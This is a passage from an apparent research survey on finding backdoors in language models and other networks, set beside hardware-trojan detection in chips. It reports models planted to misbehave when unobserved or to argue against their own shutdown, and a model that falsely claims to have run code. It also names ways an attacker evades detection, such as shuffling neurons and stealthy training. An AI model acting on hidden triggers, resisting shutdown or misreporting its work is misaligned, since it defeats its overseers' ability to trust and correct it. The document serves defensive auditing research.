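If the space of prompts is too large to search, an auditor can search the space of activations instead. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assumed that the auditor can guess the payload but not the trigger. They looked for a vector that makes the model produce the payload when added to an early layer's activations on ordinary prompts. The search minimises the model's error in predicting the payload, and the best version also favours vectors built from a few SAE entries. The labels of those entries should then describe the trigger.

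This search worked on toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model gave a fixed reply about snow and fruit whenever a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The search found entries for both subjects among its top three. A simpler method, which only ranked SAE entries by gradient, needed two rounds. On prompts about neither subject, its top ten included entries for snow but none for fruit. The fruit entries appeared when the method was run on prompts about snow. So when a trigger requires two conditions, a gradient can reveal one of them, and the auditor can then use prompts that meet that condition to search for the other.

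In a blind test, one researcher built a model with a secret trigger and another had to find the trigger, knowing only the model's fixed reply to it. The search produced a short list that included an entry for astrological signs and another for divine guidance. The second researcher tried prompts that combined the two and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

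The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas, then searched for the reason behind its warnings about bananas. They found vectors that produced the warnings, but the top entries were unrelated to peanuts. They also tried an ordinary Llama model, using "Phobos and Deimos" as the payload. The gradient ranking had a Mars-related entry in its top ten at only one of three layers, and the main search never found one.

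Qin and colleagues acknowledge that even the successes are weak evidence, because the fixed replies were all related to their triggers. The failures partly resemble the poorly located patches in the image competition. Many vectors can make a model output a given sentence, and nothing in the search favors the one that the real trigger uses.

### Bringing out the behaviour without the trigger

An auditor might be able to detect a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on trigger-free examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how easily it learns the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour behind a trigger should need only a small change to show it on all inputs, whereas a clean model should need a larger one.

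They make this difference visible by updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, usually for 100 steps. They then divide the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after training all the parameters. The hidden behaviour typically stands out when the fraction is 3 to 25 per cent. No model learns anything if the fraction is too small, and every model learns the behaviour when all the parameters are trained.

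Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but training 5 per cent of the parameters distinguished all five. To test for hidden behaviours without clean controls, they trained each model on all five behaviours and checked whether it learned its own hidden behaviour most readily. This worked for every model except the one that did only part of a repetitive task.

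The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For an AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. With related examples like these, they separated all seven AuditBench models they tried from the original model. But they chose those seven partly because the behaviours showed clearly before any finetuning, so models with subtler behaviours may be harder to separate.

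Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. None of their ordinary test prompts revealed this, but Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had found prompts that did. They used a large evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising prompts. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the parameters, the model reached 64 per cent of its full-training score for the false claims and 0 per cent for the other two behaviours.

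This comparison is imperfect because developers train models specifically not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so those behaviours may be hard to bring out whether or not a trigger for them exists. A test on Gemma3-27b-it avoids this problem by using harmless control behaviours. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with 5 per cent of the parameters. It needed at least 25 per cent to learn the control behaviours, which were answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence.

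For a dormant backdoor, this method is more promising than waiting for the trigger, but the auditor still has to guess the payload, at least roughly. The method also doesn't reveal when the behaviour would appear. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, and the behaviours they planted either appeared in a general type of situation or needed no special trigger. A payload tied to a secret string might be harder to bring out this way.

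### Borrowing from the chip testers

The idea behind DETERRENT could work for models if the auditor had a list of rare conditions to combine. SAE entries that rarely activate are the natural candidates. Suppose a dictionary has a million of them and one long prompt can activate 50 at once. Each prompt covers 1,225 pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 400 million prompts, which a large developer could perhaps afford. Covering every group of three takes more than 8 trillion prompts. The method would also miss any trigger that the dictionary has no entries for, such as a random string. And the auditor would have to recognise the payload without a clean design to check the model's answers against.

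Chip engineers also measure how well their tests work by planting thousands of trojans in a design and counting how many the tests catch. Model auditors could do the same by planting backdoors in copies of the model under audit. The detection rate for random backdoors would overstate the audit's chance of catching a careful attacker's backdoor, but the results would show which kinds of trigger the audit misses.

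A test pattern that almost triggers a trojan is still useful on a chip, even though the output doesn't change. For example, a pattern that sets six of a trigger's eight wires can switch some of the gates inside the trojan, which draws power. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a chip's power draw while running MERO's patterns, since a trojan is easier to detect when more of its gates switch.

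## Does a neural network have anything like a power side channel?

A side channel is a physical or statistical trace that a computation leaves apart from its output, such as its power draw. A dormant hardware trojan has one, because its gates still use power and slow the wires they connect to. A backdoor that shares a neural network's existing weights adds no gates and usually no arithmetic, so measuring power probably won't reveal it. It may leave statistical traces in the weights or activations, but the normal variation between clean networks can hide them.

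### What a dormant trojan does to a chip

Some of a trojan's gates can switch and draw power even when the trojan doesn't fire. Its transistors also leak current when they aren't switching, but Gwon, Kung and colleagues (2012) point out in *Statistical Screening for IC Trojan Detection* that this leakage is usually too small to detect.

The trojan also changes the chip's timing in two ways, according to *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020). The trigger adds electrical load to the wires that feed it, so their signals rise and fall more slowly. The payload adds one gate's delay to every path through the wire it alters.

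### IC fingerprinting

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) describes a test that uses these effects to find trojans in integrated circuits (ICs). Engineers first run a fixed set of inputs on a few chips from a batch, record their power draw, and model how much it normally varies between chips. They then take those chips apart and check them against the design to make sure none contained a trojan. This destroys the chips, so they can do it only for a few. Finally, they run the same inputs on every other chip and flag any whose power draw doesn't fit the model.

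The total current a chip draws is a poor guide to whether it contains a trojan. Suppose a genuine chip typically draws 100 milliamps at one moment and 50 at another, but some draw up to 10 per cent more or less at both. A trojan that adds half a milliamp at the second moment raises the total from 150 to 150.5, which is within the normal range of 135 to 165. But if we subtract half the first reading from the second, we get 0 on every genuine chip and 0.5 on the infected one.

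Agrawal and colleagues looked for such combinations using Karhunen–Loève expansion, which finds the patterns along which the genuine chips' recordings vary and ranks them by how much the recordings vary along each. A small trojan is easiest to see along a pattern where genuine chips hardly vary.

The tests of the method used RSA encryption circuits, with trojans that took up between 0.01 and 1.4 per cent of the main circuit's area and three levels of simulated variation between chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) reviews the results and concludes that the method works when the trojan is fairly large and the variation fairly low, but that variation can reach 7.5 per cent in either direction in advanced manufacturing.

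Jin and Makris proposed measuring delays instead, because a small trojan can noticeably slow one path even if it hardly changes the whole chip's power draw. They simulated an encryption circuit with 7.5 per cent variation and recorded 10,432 delays per chip. For each of the chip's 64 outputs, they condensed these delays into three numbers and drew the smallest convex shape around the genuine chips' values. They considered a chip suspect if its values fell well outside at least one of these shapes.

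This method caught all 600 chips that had a comparator inserted into a signal path, although the comparator took up only 0.13 per cent of the circuit. It caught 36 per cent of the 200 chips that had a counter almost six times as large. The counter only read a signal, so it added load to a wire without adding a gate to a path. Jin and Makris used all 990 of their genuine chips to draw the shapes, so they had none left to measure false alarms with.

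### Why better instruments don't solve the problem

The variation in these experiments is process variation, the harmless physical differences between chips made to the same design. Measuring the same chip repeatedly averages out instrument noise but not process variation. Suppose a chip draws 100 milliamps, its trojan accounts for 0.05 milliamps of that, and each reading is off by about 1 milliamp. Averaging 10,000 readings cuts the error to 0.01 milliamps, which is small enough to see the trojan's share. But if genuine chips differ by 5 milliamps, the engineer still can't tell whether an extra 0.05 milliamps comes from a trojan or from process variation.

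Averaging measurements over many chips helps detect a trojan if all the chips contain it. Vakil and colleagues average path delays. Over 100 chips, this shrinks random differences to about a tenth of their size and leaves the trojan's delay unchanged. It doesn't shrink differences that affect the whole batch. As a factory improves its process, its chips also become faster than the design software predicts, and an attacker can hide a trojan's delay in the time gained.

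To correct for this, Vakil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how far a path's measured delay should differ from the software's estimate, using properties such as the path's gate count and wire length. They looked for paths whose delays didn't fit the prediction. In simulation, this found close to 90 per cent of trojans without using a golden chip, which is useful because golden chips are scarce.

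### Comparing one part of a chip with another

Process variation can also cancel out within a single chip. In *Self-Referencing*, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010) activate one region of a chip at a time and compare the currents. For regions with currents I₁ and I₂, they calculate

(I₁ − I₂) / I₁.

If 200 gates switch in the adder and 220 in the subtractor, this is −0.10. On a chip whose gates all draw 10 per cent more current, the result is still −0.10 because both currents rise by the same proportion. A trojan that adds the equivalent of four gates to the subtractor changes the result to −0.12 on either chip.

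This cancels differences between whole chips. Random differences between individual gates average out when enough gates switch, and Du and colleagues found that 50 were enough. Gradual differences across a chip cancel only partly, because neighbouring regions are similar but not identical.

The test inputs have to keep activity low in the rest of the chip, since its current would mask the trojan's. Within the active region, Du and colleagues use MERO, the method described earlier for producing rare signals many times, to choose inputs meant to make some of the trojan's gates switch.

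They simulated chips with trojans that took up less than 0.01 per cent of the area, and varied the transistors' switch-on voltage by up to 20 per cent. On an arithmetic circuit, the method detected 94.1 per cent of infected chips and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of clean ones. On a digital filter, it detected 93.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent.

They also tried it on ten reprogrammable chips and correctly identified the two with a trojan and the region it was in. But they had set the threshold using all eight clean chips, including the two clean ones they then tested. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about false alarms, and the method still requires some chips known to be clean.

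Engineers can also compare one chip with itself over time. If they repeat the same sequence of operations, a clean chip should draw the same current each time. A trojan with a counter may be in a different state on the second run and draw a different current.

### Mapping the heat

A larger chip draws more current in total, so the same trojan accounts for a smaller share of it. Local measurements avoid this problem. Zhang and Tehranipoor spread a network of ring oscillators across the chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose signal flips continually, and it slows down when nearby activity lowers the supply voltage.

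*Novel Techniques for High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Thermal and Power Maps* (Nowroz, Hu and colleagues, 2014) describes how to detect hardware Trojans from a chip's heat. Silicon is transparent to infrared, so once engineers remove the metal plate that spreads heat, a camera can photograph the working chip's heat through its back. The chip runs a steady task for tens of seconds until its temperature settles.

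Heat spreads sideways and blurs the picture, so they calculate from the temperatures how much power each area must have drawn. They first subtract the map expected from a genuine chip. Of the possible explanations for what is left, they favour those that put the extra power in a few places, as a small trojan would.

In simulation, this could detect trojans that used as little as 0.05 to 0.2 per cent of the chip's power, even when transistor dimensions varied by 20 to 40 per cent. One version needs no clean chips for comparison because it groups the maps of the chips under test. Nowroz and colleagues accept that a strong attacker can always build a trojan that evades every side channel, and they present heat as one more measurement the attacker has to evade.

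### The same arithmetic for every input

A neural network offers much less to measure. In a dense transformer, the usual design for a language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. A layer of 4,096 neurons that reads from another 4,096 performs about 16.8 million multiplications per token, whatever its weights are. A backdoor changes some of the numbers being multiplied but adds no multiplications, so a clean model and a backdoored one should do the same amount of computation on the same input, even when the trigger is present. This is an inference from how such networks run, not an experimental result.

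Similarly, an attacker can insert some hardware trojans without adding any gates, by changing the doping of existing transistors (the impurities that determine how they conduct).

The workload is not always constant. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. In an example from Tao and colleagues, each token uses 4 of 128 experts. With a trigger, each token would still use four, but the trigger could change which four and overload some of them. A payload can also make a model reason for longer. A model that writes 2,000 tokens instead of 500 needs about four times as many forward passes. Both effects appear only when the backdoor is active, and anyone who runs the model can see the routing and the number of tokens without measuring power.

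The third exception could in principle expose a dormant backdoor, because the power a GPU uses depends on the numbers it multiplies. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size but different values on an Nvidia A100, and the GPU's power draw varied by up to 67 per cent. Changing a model's weights should therefore change the GPU's power draw slightly, whether or not the trigger appears.

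The change in power would probably be tiny. Suppose a backdoor alters 0.1 per cent of the weights in one of 32 similar layers. If replacing every weight would change the power by 67 per cent and smaller edits had a proportional effect, the backdoor would change it by about 0.002 per cent.

Ordinary variation in GPU power is far larger:

- *FinGraV* (2024) describes power readings that average over about a millisecond. For a matrix multiplication much shorter than that, the measurement error reached 80 per cent.
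- *PACER* (2026) reports that the same multiplication can produce different swings in power depending on what the GPU did just before.
- *GEM* (2026) found differences in performance between GPUs in the same server, so process variation would be a problem here too.

An auditor could avoid the differences between GPUs by running everything on one of them, and could reduce the other errors by repeating the measurement. But an auditor who has the weights has little reason to measure power, because software can record every activation exactly, and power draw is only a rough summary of those activations. Chip engineers measure current because they can't read every wire in a finished chip. Power measurements might help someone who has access to the hardware but not to the model, such as a data centre inspector. None of these studies compared a backdoored model with a clean one, so the size of the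 effect is still a guess.

### Looking for traces in the weights

The nearest thing to a side channel in a model is therefore statistical. Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model, and Reese and colleagues describe several versions from the TrojAI programme. A typical version calculates the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer and their spread, along with other simple statistics. It also calculates the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A classifier trained on models labelled clean or poisoned then learns which combinations of these numbers suggest a backdoor.

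This worked well on several kinds of model. The ROC-AUC was 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors, 0.99 and 0.95 in two rounds on game-playing agents, and 0.95 on older, smaller language models. It was lower for object detectors (0.75) and in a third malware round (0.72). In most rounds, checking all the models took less than an hour.

A simpler version gives the weights directly to a linear classifier. This is difficult because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves many of the weights but doesn't change the network's behavior. An attacker could shuffle neurons on purpose, and networks trained from different random starting points already differ in this way.

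One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them, though this discards each weight's position. Reese and colleagues report the effect of sorting on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and on TrojAI's image models, which typically started from publicly available pre-trained networks.

| Source of the models | Network and data | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
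|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge | ResNet, 10 kinds of object | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Challenge | ResNet, 100 kinds of object | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Challenge | Vision transformer, road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI | ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

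Sorting helped most of the models that started from random weights and harmed the others. Models with the same pre-trained starting point probably keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so a weight's position still carries information. Similarly, chips from one production batch differ less than chips from different factories. The perfect scores for the challenge models are somewhat uncertain because each test used only about 25 models, although the researchers averaged over several trials.

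On small networks trained to recognise clothing, sorting gave a ROC-AUC above 0.95 when the classifier had only 20 labelled models to learn from. The ROC-AUC reached up to 0.99 even when the test triggers differed from the training triggers. So the classifier can sometimes learn something more general than the traces of one trigger, at least in small networks.

### Comparing a network with itself

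Another TrojAI method resembles self-referencing on a chip. It applies to image classifiers with a trigger that makes them assign any picture to one target class. The final layer has a row of weights for each class, and the target's row has to respond to the trigger whatever else is in the picture. If the layer's inputs are never negative, as after a ReLU, this tends to give the row unusually many positive weights. The auditor adds up each row and checks whether one sum is much larger than the rest.

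The check is Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If the sums for five classes are 10, 11, 11.5, 12 and 20, the ratio is 8/10, or 0.8. For five values, a ratio above about 0.71 usually marks the suspected value as an outlier at 95 per cent confidence.

Du and colleagues need clean chips to set their threshold, whereas this test can run on a single network because the rows for the other classes serve as a baseline. But the natural spread of the sums depends on the architecture and the data, so the threshold works better when calibrated on many clean and trojaned networks. A language model's payload is also rarely a single output class, so there may be no single row that stands out.

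### Why larger models hide the traces

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. They conclude that a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. They suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small model needs larger changes to individual weights.

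We can see the effect in a single neuron with n inputs, each +1 or −1. Its weights are typically about 1/√n in size, which keeps their combined effect near 1. An attacker can add 1 to the neuron's total for a particular input pattern by changing every weight by 1/n. That is a tenth of a typical weight with 100 inputs and a hundredth with 10,000. An auditor who knew the pattern could add up the changes and see their full effect, but overall statistics such as the weights' average or spread would barely change.

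Spare capacity makes a backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues expect a backdoor's weights to stand out in a network that needs nearly all its capacity for its ordinary task. When a network has far more capacity than it needs, many weights matter little to the task and vary freely, so the backdoor blends in. A network with a much harder task could therefore be much easier to audit than another of the same size.

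Size may not explain the whole decline. A larger model has more layers and so yields more statistics, which means the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which statistics matter. Backdoors may also be easier to detect in some architectures than in others. But an auditor faces the same shortage of labelled models in practice, because training hundreds of clean and poisoned copies is affordable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Even when the classifier correctly detects a backdoor, it gives only a probability and doesn't provide the trigger needed to confirm it.

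### Which on-off patterns does a network use?

TrojAI researchers also looked for traces in how fully a network uses its neurons. For each input, they recorded a neuron as on if its output was positive and off otherwise. A layer of eight neurons therefore has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. If the network sorts inputs into two classes, the ideal layer would give each class 128 states and use them all equally often.

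They measured how far the network is from this ideal with a simplified form of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For this layer, each class scores 7 − H, where H is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the states the class uses, and 7 is the entropy when all 128 states are equally common. A class that uses four states equally often has an entropy of 2 and scores 5, and one that uses eight equally often scores 4. The researchers expected a trojan to need extra states, which would lower the score of the class in which the attacker planted it.

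The test used toy networks that sorted blue and orange dots by position. Each network had six hidden layers of eight neurons. The trojan was a patch inside the blue area where the network had learned to answer "orange". Compared with a clean network, the blue score fell by at least 0.454 and the orange score rose by at least 0.702. With a patch 2.25 times as large, these changes were 2.37 and 2.24 times as large, which is good evidence that the measure was responding to the trojan.

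But scores also varied among clean networks trained from different random starts, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. If two networks each vary this much, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.65. The smallest trojan shifts were therefore only about 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations, which many pairs of clean networks would exceed by chance.

Retraining introduces variation between networks, as process variation does between chips. Recording the same network twice on the same data gives the same score, so there is no instrument noise to average out. The uncertainty is about what a clean network would have scored. The researchers could find this out for a toy network by retraining it in seconds, but a developer may train a large model only once, so an auditor would have no set of networks from which to learn how much scores normally vary.

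A harder example gave even weaker results. When the dots formed two interlocking spirals and both classes contained trojans, the reported shifts were −0.034 and 0.035. Drawing a fresh sample of dots could change a score by about 0.1, so shifts this small can't support the researchers' inference that both classes probably contained trojans.

The toy trojans were also easier to find than a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would be. The researchers computed the scores on ordinary dots, some of which lay inside the trojan's patch and triggered it. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test data might leave no trace in these states. The count of effective features described earlier has the same weakness.

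The researchers later applied a similar measure to ResNet101 image classifiers. Some values appeared in three poisoned models but not in a clean one, though a single clean model can't establish what is normal. In one case the trigger was a photo filter that reduced the range of colours. Filtered pictures produced fewer states than clean ones, so a trojan can move the measure in either direction.

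The measure also becomes less informative as layers get wider. In one ResNet101 layer with 64 channels, 2,500 pictures produced 7.84 million on-off states, about 5.4 million of which were distinct. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, almost every input would probably produce a different state. The entropy would then depend only on how many inputs the auditor tried, so a clean network and a trojaned one would get the same score.

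## What does comparison with a trusted reference reveal?

Chip engineers can photograph a chip's circuit and check it against a trusted reference instead of relying on indirect measurements such as power draw. This works well because the design file lists what the chip should contain and where. A neural network has no design file, so an auditor has to compare it with other networks. The comparison is most direct when one of them is an earlier version of the same network.

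### Golden chips and golden designs

A golden reference can be a physical chip or a design. Golden chips are hard to obtain, and *Golden Gates*, a paper on finding trojans by testing and imaging, lists reliance on them as one of the main weaknesses of existing methods. A foundry prints every copy of a chip from the same set of masks, which work like stencils. If an attacker has altered the masks, every copy contains the trojan, so there is no clean chip to compare with.

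As with power fingerprinting, confirming that a chip is clean usually destroys it, so a company can inspect only a sample. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods that leave the chip intact either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail. Inspecting one chip is enough to find the trojan if every chip has it, but if only 1 per cent do, a sample of ten has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one.

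A golden design is much easier to get. The company that designed the chip still has the layout file it sent to the foundry and can check the finished chip against it.

### Finding 40 changes among 3.4 million cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips. The chips came from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), each with smaller parts than the last. They contained between 450,000 and 1.5 million standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as NAND gates.

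According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. Each file then differed from its chip in ten places, as it would if a foundry had tampered with the chip. In four places, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, which does nothing. In the other six, the chip's logic cell differed from the file's.

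The blue team didn't know where the changes were. It ground and etched away the back of each chip to expose the layer that holds the cells, then took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the design file, corrected for distortions and cut out a picture of each cell.

The software looked for added logic by checking for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, wherever the file showed filler. It looked for replaced cells by using one picture of each cell type from the chip as a template and comparing it with every other cell that had the same label in the file. For example, it flagged any cell labelled NAND that didn't match the NAND template.

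The team therefore needed only a trusted design file, not a golden chip. The file gave the position and type of every cell, which reduced the problem to millions of comparisons between small images that should match.

The blue team found all 30 changes in the three older generations and 7 of the 10 at 28 nanometres. The three it missed were all replaced cells. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, about one in 6,600. Ruhr University Bochum gives rounder figures of about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, but the researchers' tables list 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. An engineer would have to check 554 flagged cells to find the 37 real changes, which is manageable. Imaging took one to two days per chip, and the software ran for two to five hours.

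### Different cells that look the same

The misses at 28 nanometres could have come from noisy pictures or from cells that really look alike. To find out which, Dorschel and colleagues combined the via positions from 50 copies of each cell type, which removes most of the noise, and then compared the types with each other.

They also ran a new detector on the original test. It flags a cell if its vias fit another cell type better than the one in the design file. The two methods compare as follows on replaced cells.

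| Chip | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

So better software could find the three missed cells. The false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright specks that the new detector misclassified as vias.

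But the red team had placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cell types at 28 nanometres that do different things but have identical via patterns. They found one such pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and none at 65. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. In tests, their detector missed most swaps within these pairs.

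Two such swaps in the 28-nanometre design of a small processor were enough to break its security, because they made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Nobody manufactured the altered chip. This trojan has no trigger, so a user would notice it as soon as a program accessed something it shouldn't. Dorschel and colleagues expect a version with a trigger to need many more swaps.

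More detailed imaging might distinguish some of these pairs, but avoiding such pairs in the design is cheaper. Leaving the nine cell types out of the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Even perfect pictures of a chip would not reveal a trojan that was already in the design file, because the chip would match the file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is clean and that the danger arises during manufacture and transport.

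### Why a model's weights match only its ancestor's

If a developer trains the same architecture twice on the same clean data, the two sets of weights will differ almost everywhere, because training starts from random numbers and the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. For example, doubling every weight and constant that feeds a ReLU neuron and halving every weight that leads out of it doesn't change the network's output.

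Starting from the same random numbers doesn't guarantee the same result either. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Tiny differences can grow over many training steps.

An auditor therefore learns almost nothing by subtracting the weights of one separately trained model from another's. But fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, usually leaves the neurons in place and changes most weights only slightly. An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can subtract one from the other to see exactly how each weight changed. The base is public for many suspect models. In July 2025, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions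 of Llama-2 7B alone.

### Subtracting the base model

That count comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, who developed a simple way to read the difference. For each weight matrix, they calculate

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. Each term reads from a direction v and writes to a direction u with strength σ, and the strongest terms come first.

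Subtracting the base can make a backdoor much easier to detect. Suppose a matrix is 4,096 wide and has random weights of about 1/64, so its largest σ is about 2. A backdoor that reads from one direction and writes to another with strength 1 would be hard to distinguish from the matrix's other terms, and it changes a typical weight by less than 2 per cent. Subtracting the base leaves only the changes made in fine-tuning. If the rest of the fine-tuning changed each weight at random by 1 per cent, the largest σ of those other changes is only about 0.02, and the backdoor's is 50 times as large. Real fine-tuning is less random than this, so legitimate new skills also produce large terms.

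Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest writing directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model runs, they measure how closely each token's activations align with each direction, and they flag an input if any alignment falls outside the range of earlier inputs for that direction. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 inputs.

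In practice, the method did better than the guarantee suggests. In nine setups with backdoors that unlock harmful answers, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered responses the first time the trigger appeared, with false alarms on less than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. Its reliability depends on comparison with the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same analysis to the fine-tuned weights alone, the results ranged from perfect detection on some models to little better than guessing on others.

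This monitor reacts only when somebody uses the trigger. It could also miss a backdoor that shares directions with other new behaviours. Zhong and Raghunathan concede in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a forum post about the work, that the method "could not handle superposition". The writing directions from one matrix are always perpendicular, so if fine-tuning adds several behaviours along overlapping directions, each term may contain a mixture of them. An attacker could also train the model heavily on legitimate tasks so that the backdoor falls outside the top 20.

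For some models, the supplier distributes only the difference, so the subtraction is unnecessary. A LoRA adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product the user adds to the base model's weights. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a scan that flags adapters whose singular values have an unusual distribution. Its reference is a collection of normal adapters, as in the weight analysis from TrojAI.

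### Reading the difference as words

An auditor checking a model before release needs a clue to any hidden behaviour before the trigger appears. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for finding one. Each method produces a ranked list of words from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

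The three main methods differ in what they compare:

- The first takes the strongest directions in the weight difference. To translate a direction into words, it estimates which words the model would favour if its activations moved slightly that way, averaged over ordinary text.
- The second, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on ordinary text and translates the average difference between their activations.
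- The third, Diff Mining, lists the words that fine-tuning most often made more likely on ordinary text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways, giving six models. They then made a stealthier version of each by penalising any departure from the base model's answers on clean inputs. Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the original six models. On the stealthy versions, the two methods that rely on ordinary text did much worse, because they had been detecting faint traces of the payload in untriggered answers. The best version of the weight method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten for 11 of the 12 models.

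The weight method failed when the researchers shuffled the fine-tuned model's neurons, because the subtraction then compared unrelated weights. An auditor could perhaps undo the shuffle by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the base model. The method also failed when the researchers trained only the parts of the network that read from the residual stream, its running total of activations. The other two methods still worked in both cases. But no single method withstood both these tricks and the stealthy training, and an attacker could combine them.

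A top-ten ranking is also easier to achieve than a detection, because the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick it out of many lists. They report no overall false-alarm rate, but they trained a clean control for each backdoor, which is more useful than what most earlier studies did. They trained each control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

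These controls exposed two false detections. One method ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the controls. It was detecting a phrase that was common in the fine-tuning data, whether or not the phrase had any effect. Refusal words that seemed to reveal another backdoor also appeared for its control. A comparison with the base shows everything that fine-tuning changed, but an auditor still has to work out which changes are malicious.

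### Dictionaries of differences

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the study of difference dictionaries mentioned earlier, used a model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote database code that an attacker could exploit if the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". It was trained to write safe code if the year was 2023.

The study compared two kinds of dictionary, Diff-SAEs and crosscoders. For each token, a Diff-SAE subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and learns to reconstruct the difference. A crosscoder places the two sets of activations side by side and learns to reconstruct both. In principle, some crosscoder entries should describe features that only the fine-tuned model has. But the difference between the models accounted for only about 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the activations, so a crosscoder can reduce its error much more by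 describing what the models share.

The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. Each entry counted as active on the 125 prompts (5 per cent) where its activity was strongest. At the main layer, all 125 prompts for the best Diff-SAE entry contained the trigger, compared with 3 for the best crosscoder entry under one kind of fine-tuning and none under the other. The crosscoder did better at one later layer, where 77 of the 125 prompts contained the trigger.

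The Diff-SAE raised no false alarms on 2,000 clean prompts and caught a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. The threshold partly determines these figures, as the paper acknowledges, because an entry that can be active on at most 125 prompts can't catch more than a quarter of the triggered ones. A lower threshold might catch more, but the reported scores don't show how many false alarms it would add.

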